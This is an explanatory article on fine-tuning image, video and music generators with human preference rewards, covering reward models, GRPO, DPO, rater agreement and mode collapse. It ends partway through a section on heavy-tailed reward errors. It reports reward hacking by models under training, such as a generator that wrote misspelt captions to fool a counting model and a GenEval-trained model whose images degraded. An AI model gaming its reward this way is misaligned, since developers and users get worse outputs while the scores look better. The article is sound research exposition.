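# Reward hacking and mode collapse when generative models are fine-tuned on human preferences

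## How a generator is fine-tuned on human preferences

Generative models turn a prompt into an image, a video, a piece of music or a text. Developers first train such a model to imitate a very large body of existing material, then fine-tune it on something closer to what its users want. One widespread kind of fine-tuning uses human preferences. People judge a sample of outputs, and further training makes outputs of the kind they liked more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with the success of ChatGPT, and developers of image and video generators have since adopted it.

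Imitation alone falls short because fitting the data and pleasing viewers are different goals. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) note in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that changes that make an image model fit its data more closely often make its images look worse. Training on preferences aims directly at pleasing viewers, and people do tend to like the results better, but two problems recur. In reward hacking, the model learns to earn high scores without producing outputs people like. In mode collapse, its outputs become more alike. Both problems arise from how the training normally works.

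### The generator as a distribution

A generator can produce many different outputs for the same prompt. For example, two requests for "a dog on the moon" with different random seeds return two different pictures. The model has learned a probability distribution, p(x | c), over possible outputs x given a prompt c, and each picture is one sample from it. The reference model, p_ref(x | c), is the same generator before preference training.

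Most current image, video and audio generators draw their samples by removing noise step by step. Flow matching, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe as the dominant choice in recent image and video models, works as follows. Training takes a real image x₀ and a block of random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

The mixture goes from the clean image at t = 0 to pure noise at t = 1. A network receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt, and learns to predict the "velocity" ε − x₀, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the velocity, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, takes 40 such steps by default. A sound generator can do the same with an array of numbers that encodes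 audio.

Older diffusion models also go from noise to image in steps, but their standard samplers add a little fresh noise at each step. Each step is therefore a draw from a Gaussian distribution, and its probability has a simple formula. The probability of the finished image has no such formula, because a great many paths could have led to it. Flow models, by contrast, use a deterministic sampler, so the initial noise is the only source of randomness.

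### From people's answers to a reward model

Fine-tuning starts with a model that already follows prompts. Developers collect human judgements of outputs, fit a reward model to those judgements, and train the generator to score higher on the reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets out the same steps formally and writes each human judgement as a function of the output and random noise.

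Judgements come as ratings or comparisons. The LAION aesthetics predictor, a reward model that many early experiments used, learned from 176,000 human ratings of images on a scale from 1 to 10. It is only one linear layer on top of the embeddings of CLIP, a pretrained network that represents images and text as vectors. PickScore, another common reward model, learned from people's choices between two images made from the same prompt.

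Comparisons need a rule that turns "a is better than b" into numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each output has a hidden score r(x, c), and that the chance of a person preferring a to b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b | c) = σ(r(a, c) − r(b, c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a and b are two outputs for the prompt c, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance that people prefer a, a gap of 1 in its favour gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To fit the reward model, developers take a pretrained network that reads images and text, have it output a score, and adjust its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(a, c) − r(b, c)) over all pairs, where a is the output people preferred in each pair.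 The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt changes nothing, and a Bradley-Terry score has no zero point that separates good pictures from bad.

Ratings avoid this, since a reward model can learn to predict the rating itself. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches while building rewards for an image model from Alibaba's Qwen team. They fine-tuned the same vision-language model once on pairs, with the Bradley-Terry loss, and once on scores from 1 to 5, with a squared-error loss, then trained an image generator with each reward model. The generator trained with the score-based reward made images with finer texture and fewer artefacts. They attribute this to scores recording how good an image is, while comparisons record only which image is better. However, the evidence they show is a set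 of side-by-side images, and their annotators used different rubrics for pairs and scores, so the format may not be the whole cause. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), a report on a family of image and video models, cites ablations in favour of rewards that compare images with each other during training, so it seems unsettled which approach works better.

### The objective

With a reward model r in hand, the natural aim is a high average score. Left to itself, that aim can carry the generator a long way from anything the reward model saw in its own training, so the standard objective adds a cost for moving away from the reference model:

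maximise E[r(x, c)] − β·KL(p ‖ p_ref)

E[r(x, c)] is the expected reward, the average score over outputs x that the generator p samples for the prompt c. KL(p ‖ p_ref) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over those same outputs of log p(x | c) − log p_ref(x | c). It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as p concentrates on outputs that are rare under p_ref. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Only the reward matters when β = 0, while a very large β keeps p close to p_ref.

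Suppose the tuned generator keeps only outputs that made up a tenth of the reference model's probability. The divergence in the penalty is then log 10, or about 2.3. If it keeps only a hundredth, the divergence is about 4.6. Each further tenfold narrowing adds the same amount, and whether it raises the objective depends on β and on how much reward the narrower set brings. The objective has an exact solution, which determines how far the generator should narrow.

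For flow models, the KL penalty is easy to compute. Liu and colleagues show that at each step it reduces to the squared difference between the velocities predicted by the tuned and reference networks, times a known factor. Computing it also requires running the reference network, so some teams leave the penalty out to save memory and computation. *ContentV* (2025) reports doing this for a video model trained with limited compute.

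### Three ways to raise the score

Methods differ mainly in how they find out which change to the generator's weights would raise the reward. One family uses policy gradients, a standard tool of reinforcement learning. Black and colleagues treat the denoising chain as a series of decisions: the state is the current noisy image, the action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next, and the reward arrives only at the end. Their algorithm, DDPO, generates a batch of images, scores them, and follows the gradient

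E[ r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

where ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) is the change in the weights that would make that particular denoising step more probable. Every step on the way to a high-scoring image becomes more likely and, once the scores are centred on their average, every step toward a low-scoring one becomes less likely. This is where the Gaussian steps pay off, since the formula needs the probability of single steps and never that of the whole image. The reward enters only as a number, so anything that returns a number will do. Black and colleagues trained one generator to make images that compress to small JPEG files, and it learned to remove backgrounds and smooth what remained.

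Flow-GRPO carries this approach over to flow models. Group relative policy optimisation, GRPO, comes from language models. It samples a group of G outputs for one prompt and gives each an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then reinforces outputs with a positive advantage and suppresses those with a negative one, and it limits the size of each update. The group average replaces the separate value network that older methods train to predict the expected reward. Such a method needs randomness in sampling, which a deterministic sampler lacks. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrite the sampler to add noise at every step and correct for it, which keeps the distribution of images at each noise level the same. They also generate their training images in 10 steps instead of 40. The images are rougher, but comparisons within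 a group remain informative, and training runs over four times faster. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) notes that DanceGRPO, a method from the same year, applies GRPO to both image and video generators.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between rewards. If four images score 3, 3, 3 and 5, the last has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others −0.58. If they score 3.00, 3.00, 3.00 and 3.02, the advantages are the same. A difference that no viewer would notice, or a small error of the reward model, can therefore affect the generator's training as much as a real improvement. Xu and colleagues filter their training prompts by the range of rewards within a group.

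Most reward models are neural networks, so the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel is available. Policy gradients don't use this information. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that does, called DRaFT. It generates an image, scores it, and applies the chain rule backwards through the reward model and then the denoising steps to find how each weight should change to raise the score. Going back through all 50 steps could make the gradients explode. Going back through only the last few worked better, and using only the last one was the most compute-efficient. ReFL, an earlier method, stops denoising at a random late step, predicts the finished image in a single step, and takes the gradient of that prediction's score. On the LAION aesthetic score, DRaFT learned more than 200 times faster than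 DDPO. However, the reward must be differentiable, which rules out file sizes and object counts without a smooth substitute. DRaFT's basic objective also has no KL penalty.

Direct preference optimisation, DPO, does without a reward model. Any tuned generator implies a score for each output, namely how much more probable it has made that output than the reference model did. Putting this implied score into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that trains the generator directly on people's choices. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, give it in this form, for a pair in which people preferred a to b:

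loss = −log σ( β·log[p(a | c) / p_ref(a | c)] − β·log[p(b | c) / p_ref(b | c)] )

Nobody can compute the probabilities in this formula for an image generator, so Diffusion-DPO, a method by Wallace and colleagues, uses denoising errors instead. It adds noise to both images in a pair and has the tuned model and the reference model each try to remove it. The loss falls when the tuned model improves on the reference model's error by more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. Training needs no new images, which saves computation, but the pairs stay fixed while the generator becomes less like the models that produced them. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an online version that kept drawing new pairs from a recent copy of the generator did better than training on fixed pairs.

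*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the policy-gradient and backpropagation methods estimate the same quantity, the direction in which each denoising step should change to raise the final reward. ReFL's form of backpropagation gives steady estimates, but they are badly biased early in the chain, where the image is still mostly noise and the finished picture is hard to predict. Policy gradients give unbiased estimates that become erratic toward the end of the chain. Direct comparisons between the families are hard to interpret because each team preferred the method it had developed or tuned, on its own model and rewards. Liu and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO beat every version of DPO they tried. *Seedance 1.0* (2025), on ByteDance's video model, reports that maximising the reward directly was more efficient and effective than DPO, PPO (the clipped policy-gradient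 method on which GRPO builds) or GRPO.

### What developers use in 2026

Among image models whose developers described their training in 2026, variants of GRPO appear to be the most common method. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count over 200 papers on GRPO since the middle of 2025, covering images, video, speech and 3D shapes. The Qwen team's reports show a shift toward GRPO. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes large-scale training with DPO and keeps GRPO for small refinements at the end. In *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the preference stage uses a GRPO-based method with separate reward models for aesthetics, match to the prompt, portraits, instruction following and visual consistency. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes a GRPO stage after supervised fine-tuning, and *Lance* (2026) describes a GRPO stage whose reward comes from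 text-recognition software that checks the lettering in the image.

Video generators are fine-tuned differently, mostly because good rewards for video are hard to build. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) reports that PPO-style training against a reward model is still fairly uncommon for video, and that DPO is attractive because it needs no reward model. *Avatar V* (2026) describes a system that animates a person from a reference video. Its training combines several rewards with a KL penalty and also supports DPO on human-annotated pairs. The clearest production examples of backpropagation through the reward are video models from 2025, including Seedance 1.0 and ContentV.

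Xu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen-Image-2.0 to generate images and another to edit them, each against its own set of rewards, and then merged the two by training a single model to reproduce the velocities of both. The outcome depended heavily on how they used classifier-free guidance, a common technique that exaggerates the effect of the prompt during sampling. When they used guidance in both sampling and the training loss, image quality eventually collapsed. When they used it in neither, the model gradually lost artistic styles and knowledge of the world. Using it only for sampling avoided both problems. In a public arena where people compare images, the finished model improved moderately on its predecessor, gaining 78 Elo points in generation and 93 in editing. Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry scores on another scale, so people should prefer the tuned model's image about 61% of the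 time and its edit about 63%.

### Reward hacking and mode collapse

Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises while the model gets worse at what people wanted from it. Black and colleagues tried to teach a generator to draw the requested number of animals by training it on prompts of the form "n animals". A vision-language model, LLaVA, described each image, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. The generator learned to write text on the images. One sample shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA based its count on the lettering, so the reward went up although the number of turtles was still wrong.

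Mode collapse occurs when the generator puts nearly all its probability on a few kinds of output and drops others that are equally good. (Model collapse is a different problem, in which models degrade when trained on their own outputs.) Clark and colleagues observed mode collapse when they trained on the aesthetic score with prompts that named common animals. The images improved at first, but later the generator kept producing very similar high-scoring pictures. A viewer might like any one of these pictures, but a user who asked for twenty would notice the lack of variety.

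The turtle example shows that hacking does not depend on collapse, because misspelt captions would fool LLaVA as well over a thousand different ponds as over one. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without a KL penalty on several rewards. One was GenEval, a benchmark that uses object detectors to check whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, but the images became visibly worse, and DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. Training on PickScore gave evidence that collapse can also occur without hacking. PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.41 and DeQA rose slightly to 4.16, but the outputs converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical images.

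For the PickScore result, Liu and colleagues measured quality with automatic metrics, which they suspect overlap with PickScore, so the metrics might have missed some damage. They judged the loss of variety only by looking at samples. A KL penalty prevented both failures in their runs with little loss of reward (GenEval stayed at 0.95, and PickScore reached 23.31), though training took longer.

Both teams count the loss of variety as a form of reward hacking, which is fair if variety is among the things people wanted. Clark and colleagues add that such hacking points to deficiencies in the reward. For the turtles, the remedy is then a reward model that can count. The collapsed generator is harder to fix. Its reward model may already score every picture correctly, and a more accurate one would not bring the variety back, because it would still score each picture separately.

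## What a rating of one output tells the model, and what it leaves out

People's judgements of single outputs, or of two side by side, contain information about quality, but for images, video and music they are a weak signal. Better data can reduce several measurement problems: each answer contains little information, raters disagree, one score covers a whole work, averaging hides differences in taste, and raters may favour the familiar. But even perfect raters could not detect repetition across a model's outputs through separate ratings.

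### The information in one answer

A rater who picks one of two images gives one of two possible answers, so the choice carries at most one bit of information. It carries less when raters make mistakes. Suppose that one image really is better, that either is equally likely to be the better one, and that the rater picks it 70% of the time. The number of bits in the answer is then

I = 1 − H(0.7), where H(q) = −q·log₂ q − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q)

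H is the entropy, the uncertainty about which image is better that remains after the rater has answered. Here it is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737, or 0.88 bit, so the answer provides about 0.12 bit. A rater who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bit, and one who is right 60% of the time provides only 0.03. Information falls much faster than accuracy. Halving a rater's edge over guessing, from 20 points to 10, cuts the information to about a quarter.

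A rating on a five-point scale can carry more, up to log₂ 5 or about 2.3 bits, though noise reduces that too. Either amount is tiny compared with what a generator gets from imitation. In flow matching, every training image supplies a target velocity for each element of the image array, while in preference training an image supplies one score. Preference training can still work because the pretrained model can already make images and only needs adjusting, though it takes many answers from raters to learn which adjustment to make.

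The answers also pass through a reward model before they reach the generator. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on 500 pairs of images, all generated by SDXL. With ties excluded, the models picked the image that people preferred in 51% to 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. One of them, MPS, was right on 83.5% of pairs in HPDv2, an older public test set, but on only 50.7% of the SDXL pairs, probably because images from a single generator are close in quality. GRPO depends on comparisons between such images, and at 60% accuracy each comparison provides about 0.03 bit of information about which image people prefer.

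### How far raters agree

Raters' accuracy is hard to observe because nobody has a separate record of which output is better, so researchers measure agreement between raters instead. Two raters who each independently pick the better output 70% of the time agree on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²).

Raw agreement can also be high for the wrong reason. Two raters who each call nine videos in ten "good", at random, will match on 82% of them. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

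κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how common each answer is. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is similar, and some versions count near misses on a scale as partial agreement.

*VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) hired 20 raters to grade generated videos as bad, average or good on five aspects, and checked their agreement in two trials before the main work. *VideoScore2* (2025) used 15 raters, a five-point scale and a checklist for each aspect. VisionReward (Xu and colleagues) broke the judgement into yes/no questions and gave annotators more than ten worked examples for each judgement. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators passed or failed single videos and also compared pairs.

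| Project | Task | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Video, 3 grades, 5 aspects, trial of 30 | 63–73% | κ 0.27 to 0.49 |
| He and colleagues | The same, trial of 100 | 57–91% | κ −0.09 to 0.57 |
| *VideoScore2* | Video, 5 grades, 3 aspects, two trials of 30 | 80–97% within one grade | alpha 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Xu and colleagues | Images, 61 yes/no questions | 89.3% | – |
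| Xu and colleagues | Video, 64 yes/no questions | 89.3% | – |
| Lian and colleagues | Video, pass or fail | 77% | κ 0.49 |
| Lian and colleagues | Video, comparison of pairs | 55% | κ 0.35 |

The lowest kappa values come from the 100-video trial, at 0.09 for visual quality and −0.09 for factual consistency. Lian and colleagues blame blurred boundaries between neighbouring grades. That may be part of the reason, but the raters' grades matched 79% of the time on visual quality and 73% on factual consistency. When grades match often but kappa is near zero, it is usually because almost every video got the same grade, which leaves little variation for raters to agree on. The raters disagreed more clearly about how well the video fit the prompt, where grades matched only 57% of the time and kappa was 0.13. Kappa was about 0.56 for motion and for consistency over time.

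VisionReward's 89%, by contrast, may overstate agreement, because it is not corrected for chance and some of the questions have lopsided answers, which Xu and colleagues had to rebalance before training. Agreement of 89% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8 if yes and no are equally common, but about 0.4 if nine answers in ten are the same.

The pass/fail experiment is the most direct test of format, because the same annotators did both tasks, but its raw percentages exaggerate the difference. A two-way choice with a kappa of 0.35 would show raw agreement of at least 67%, so the comparison task evidently offered more than two answers, probably including ties. Kappa adjusts for that and is still higher for pass/fail. The raters in *VideoScore2* used five grades and reached much higher agreement, after pilot rounds of 30 to 50 videos with feedback from reviewers. We can't rank the formats from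 these numbers, because the videos and the measures differ too much. The results suggest, though, that training the raters and defining the question matter at least as much as the number of possible answers.

### Music, where ratings are scarce

Music takes longer to rate than images because a person has to listen to it. In *DRAGON*, Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025) found no large open collection of preferences for generated music and built their own, Dynamo Music Aesthetics (DMA). For it, 63 raters gave 2,301 ratings, from 1 to 5, to 1,676 clips made from 800 prompts. The clips last 34 seconds on average. In the first phase, users typed a prompt and rated the piece that came back. In the second, they rated four pieces per prompt, with some human-made music mixed in. The human-made pieces averaged 3.97, while the generated pieces averaged between 2.5 and 3.3, depending on where the prompts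 came from.

The 2,301 ratings average about 1.4 per clip. At least 1,051 of the clips have only one rating, so agreement can't be checked on most of the dataset. Even without noise, this many five-point ratings would contain at most about 5,300 bits, or less than 700 bytes. By contrast, MusicRL, an earlier system, collected 285,000 comparisons.

The usual automatic score for music, the CLAP score, is a poor substitute when ratings are this scarce. It measures how close a clip's embedding is to its prompt's embedding. On DMA, its correlation with human ratings was 0.194, so it accounts for less than 4% of their variance. Among clips made from the same prompt, which are the ones a training method has to choose between, the rank correlation was 0.135. Bai and colleagues did considerably better with a small reward model trained on DMA. On held-out clips, it reached a correlation of 0.576 overall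 and 0.484 within prompts. A few thousand ratings can therefore be worth having, although the best predictor Bai and colleagues found still does not capture much of what listeners respond to.

### One score for a whole work

Suppose an image has a beautiful sky and a hand with six fingers, and raters give it 3 out of 5. They took off two points for the hand, but the rating doesn't record the reason. GRPO reinforces the whole image, including the hand, if 3 is above the average for its group. If 3 is below average, it discourages the whole image, including the sky.

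Having many samples partly solves this problem. Images with normal hands will score higher on average, and the other differences will tend to cancel. But this takes many images, and more when a work has more parts that can vary. Backpropagation does give each pixel its own gradient, but that gradient comes from the reward model rather than from a rater.

A single rating leaves out more when the work is longer. DMA's raters gave each piece one overall rating because the dataset was too small to split the ratings by aspect. When Bai and colleagues applied their reward model to separate ten-second excerpts, the scores within a piece had a standard deviation of 0.24, about a third of the 0.76 across the whole dataset. These scores are predictions, not human ratings, but they suggest that a single rating leaves out real differences between passages.

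Developers can instead ask about several aspects. VisionReward's questions lead to a score that anyone can take apart:

R = Σᵢ wᵢ·[answer i is yes]

Each bracket is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and Xu and colleagues fit the weights wᵢ to people's choices between pairs. The score predicts those choices better as the number of questions grows. The separate answers also reveal side effects that the total hides. When the team used Diffusion-DPO to tune SDXL on ordinary overall preferences, the tuned model shifted unevenly across 18 sub-dimensions, as did the preferred images in its training data. To correct this, they trained only on pairs in which one image was at least as good as the other on every dimension. An aspect score still shows only the kind of fault, not its location, so a low mark for visual quality could come from any part of any frame.

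When a score is split into aspects, each aspect has its own label noise. Wang, Xie and Nakayama (2026), in *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions*, estimated how risky each training video's label was on each of five aspects. They measured how strongly the label influenced the reward model, since mislabelled examples tend to have a large influence. Risk on visual quality had almost no relation to risk on the amount of motion, so a video with a good label for one could have a bad label for the other. Removing the riskiest videos separately for each aspect raised the average correlation with human scores from 68.3 to 69.6 (out of 100), while filtering on a single combined measure lowered it to 67.8. The gain is modest, and the method cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on a difficult video.

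### Whose taste the score describes

Low agreement among raters can reflect differences in taste rather than mistakes. Suppose half of a group rates watercolours 5 and photographs 1, and the other half does the reverse, so both kinds average 3. A bland digital painting that everyone rates 3.5 has the highest average, although nobody likes it best. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings will correctly predict the averages and steer the generator towards the digital painting.

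Comparisons have a related problem, which is that the reward for an image depends partly on which other images the developers happened to include. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) draws on earlier work by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that pooling raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose four raters rank three images A, B, C and another three rank them B, C, A. Image A wins 8 comparisons (two for each of the first four raters), B wins 10 and C wins 3. B gets the highest reward, although four of the seven raters prefer A to B. If C had not been in the pool, A would have come first.

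Some differences between raters are easier to correct, such as how harshly they score. One person's 3 may be another's 4, and Bai and colleagues tried adjusting DMA's ratings for this. The adjustment helped one version of their reward model and hurt another, perhaps because an average of 37 ratings per person was too few. It also can't correct for differences in taste, because shifting and rescaling a person's scores can't change whether they rated a watercolour above a photograph.

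Training the raters can hide their disagreements. He and colleagues found that several of their raters were too lenient and intervened to make their ratings match the team's own understanding of the criteria. This is sensible for judging whether a video shows what the prompt asked for, but for judging how attractive it looks, higher agreement may only show that the raters have learned the researchers' taste.

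### A preference for the familiar

Averaging over enough people removes mistakes that differ from person to person. It does not remove a bias that everybody shares. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters share a preference for typical outputs. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and to judge material as better when it is easy to process. The paper models the effect on a reward as

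r(x, c) = r_true(x, c) + α·log p_ref(x | c) + ε(c)

Here r_true is the real quality of output x for prompt c, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. The reference model's log-probability is a proxy for how typical the output is, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is above zero and two outputs are equally good, the one the reference model produces more often gets the higher score.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when typicality was measured with one base model (Llama 3.1 405B) and 0.65 with another (GLM 4.5), each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was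 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, though GPT-4 rather than people made the judgements in one of them.

The weakness of this test is that it matches answers only on correctness. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer and better organised, and a language model may well assign the clearer one a higher probability. Part of α could then reflect quality that the correctness rating leaves out. A stricter test would also match answers on clarity and completeness.

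If the bias is real, it can reduce variety. Among outputs of equal true quality, the KL-penalised objective is highest when each output's probability is proportional to p_ref(x | c)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β. When α equals β, γ is 2, and an output that was three times as common as another becomes nine times as common. The experiment supports a preference for typical text, but it does not establish how much narrowing that preference causes, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output. For answers of 200 tokens, α on the formula's scale is 200 times smaller. With β = 0.1, a measured α of 0.57 would then give a γ of about 1.03, instead of the 6.7 that comes from putting 0.57 straight into the formula.

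The paper's preference data are all text, so its results do not show whether the same bias affects ratings of images, video or music. The psychological findings give some reason to expect it, since people's liking for what is familiar and easy to take in is not limited to reading. The same test would be difficult to use on images, because the probability of a finished image is hard to compute and may be a poor measure of how typical the image looks to a person. Researchers could instead compare pairs of images rated equally for technical quality and fit to the prompt, and check whether people prefer the one more similar to other images of the same subject.

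### One hundred copies of one picture

Suppose one generator answers 100 requests for a picture of a dog on the moon with the same excellent picture each time, and a second answers them with 100 different pictures that are just as good. If raters see the pictures one at a time and give each a 4.5, both generators average 4.5, even if the raters have perfect judgement.

The expected reward E[r(x, c)] doesn't measure repetition, because it depends only on how much probability the generator gives to outputs of each score. Moving probability between two outputs with the same score leaves it unchanged, even when one of them ends up with all of the probability. The hundredth similar picture is disappointing because of the other ninety-nine, but the reward function takes only one picture at a time as input.

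GRPO compares several outputs at once, but it still scores each one separately. If four images each score 4.5, they all have an advantage of zero whether they are identical or different, so their scores provide no signal for updating the generator.

Zhang and colleagues asked language models for jokes with an ordinary prompt and with one that requests five answers along with their probabilities, which makes the answers more varied. When they used the ordinary prompt five times to request a joke about cars, they got the same joke about a flat tyre each time. Across the whole joke task, the second prompt raised Claude 4 Sonnet's diversity score from 17 to 60, while the average quality of its jokes, as graded by another language model, went from 84.4 to 84.6. GPT-4.1's diversity rose from 27 to 60, and its quality fell from 84.3 to 83.4. A developer who saw only these quality scores would hardly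 notice the change in diversity. The quality of Llama 3.1 70B's jokes fell more, from 84 to 76.

### What better ratings can repair

Three remedies have support in recent work: simple yes/no labels, calibrated ratings, and more raters for each item. They address different weaknesses.

| Weakness | Yes/no labels | Calibrated ratings | More raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little information | Partly, with many questions | No | Yes, at a cost |
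| Noise | Partly | Partly | Yes, for independent mistakes |
| One score for the whole | Partly, with separate questions | Partly, with separate aspects | No |
| Averaged taste | No | No | Only with separate scores for different groups |
| Preference for the familiar | Possibly, but untested | No | No |
| Repetition | No | No | No |

SoliReward is the most developed version of yes/no labelling for video. Its annotators pass or fail one video at a time on physical plausibility, deformed subjects, and match to the prompt. Lian and colleagues labelled 250,000 training videos this way. For training, they then paired each video that passed with one that failed, even when the two came from different prompts. Pairs across prompts also put all videos on a common scale, which comparisons within one prompt cannot do.

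Pass/fail labels do not rank the videos that pass, and a standard Bradley-Terry loss leaves the reward model free to score some of them far above others for superficial reasons. A generator can exploit such peaks. Lian and colleagues therefore added pairs in which both videos had passed, with the loss

−½·log σ(Δ) − ½·log σ(−Δ)

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest when Δ is zero, so it pulls passing videos towards the same score. The change barely affected the reward model's accuracy, which went from 77.6% to 78.3%. Yet when they trained HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, the version trained with the new reward scored 0.900 on an automatic benchmark of how realistic people look, against 0.869 with the standard loss and 0.843 before training. Equal scores also remove one reason for the generator to favour a particular kind of good video. They offer no reward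 for making several kinds, and a video that copies the previous hundred still passes.

Raters' preference for the familiar might also have less influence on their answers to yes/no questions, though none of the work described here has tested this. Whether a hand has five fingers is less a matter of taste than whether a picture is attractive. For the same reason, yes/no questions are better suited to finding faults than to judging beauty or originality.

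Calibration tries to clean the ratings after people give them. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Human Sense*, worked with a public set of 8,799 videos, each with marks from four annotators on nine aspects. They kept the marks where all four agreed, or where only one differed by no more than a point. They trained a scoring model on those videos and replaced the marks on all the others with its predictions. They then trained a reward model to predict a probability distribution over possible scores for each video. Three video generators trained with this reward model did slightly better than with one trained on the raw marks. Their averages over seven benchmark measures were 1.4 to 2.1 points higher, although the consistency of the main subject was worse in two of them.

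A distribution over scores could represent differences in taste by distinguishing marks of 1, 1, 5 and 5 from four marks of 3, which have the same average. However, Zhai and colleagues use a single point as the target for each video, and the loss is lowest when the predicted distribution shrinks onto that point. Where the annotators disagreed, the target is the scoring model's estimate of what a consensus would have been. The method therefore treats all disagreement as noise and removes it. That is reasonable for a question such as whether the colours match the prompt, but for aesthetic quality it may discard a minority's preferences. The replacement marks also add no new human information, because the scoring model learned only from marks that people had already given.

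The most direct way to reduce noise is to have more raters judge each item. If each rater picks the better of two outputs 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five is right 84% of the time and the majority of nine 90%. On a fixed budget, however, this means rating fewer items, and repeated answers about the same pair are partly redundant. Nine answers carry about 1.07 bits in total if each is about a different pair, but at most one bit if all are about the same pair. A team that only wants to train a reward model may therefore do better to have its raters judge different pairs, repeating just enough of them to measure how noisy the raters are.

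Extra raters help with differences in taste only if the developers keep the individual answers. With enough answers from each person, the developers could train separate reward models for groups with different preferences, such as people who prefer watercolours and people who prefer photographs. If they average the answers instead, more raters only make the average more precise. Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they all share, and it doesn't break the tie between the two dog generators as long as each answer concerns a single picture. To break the tie, the developers would have to show raters several outputs for the same prompt together and use a reward that scores the set.

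## How generators exploit a reward model, and what makes it harder

A reward model trained on noisy, biased ratings scores some outputs higher than they deserve. Preference training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including these overrated ones as well as good ones. The harm depends on how large the scoring errors are and which outputs they affect.

### Selecting for error

Suppose that an output's score is its true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best of 1,000 samples then scores about 4.6. For a given score s, the expected true quality is

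E[quality | s] = s · σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

where σ_q² and σ_e² are the variances of quality and error. Since the variances are equal, half of the winning score is error, and the winner's true quality averages only 2.3. Picking the best sample by true quality would have given 3.2.

Drawing more samples widens the gap between score and quality. The best of a million samples scores about 6.9, of which 3.4 is quality and the rest is error. Training with a KL penalty has the same effect in this example. At the optimum, quality and error each average 1/β, so lowering the penalty weight β raises both equally.

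The reward model's score therefore overestimates quality, but quality keeps improving, whereas in reward hacking it gets worse. Errors in the score can stop or reverse the improvement if extreme errors are far more common than in a normal distribution, or if the size of the errors depends on the quality of the output.

### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors in the reward model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), as with financial returns.

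The proof constructs a bad generator directly. Take all outputs that score above some threshold t, and raise their total probability to c/t, where c is a constant. Each of them scores more than t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average score. The cost in KL divergence is about

(c/t) · log[ (c/t) / P(score > t) ]

where P(score > t) is their probability under the reference model. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t rises. Since c can be any number, some generator reaches any average score at almost no cost.

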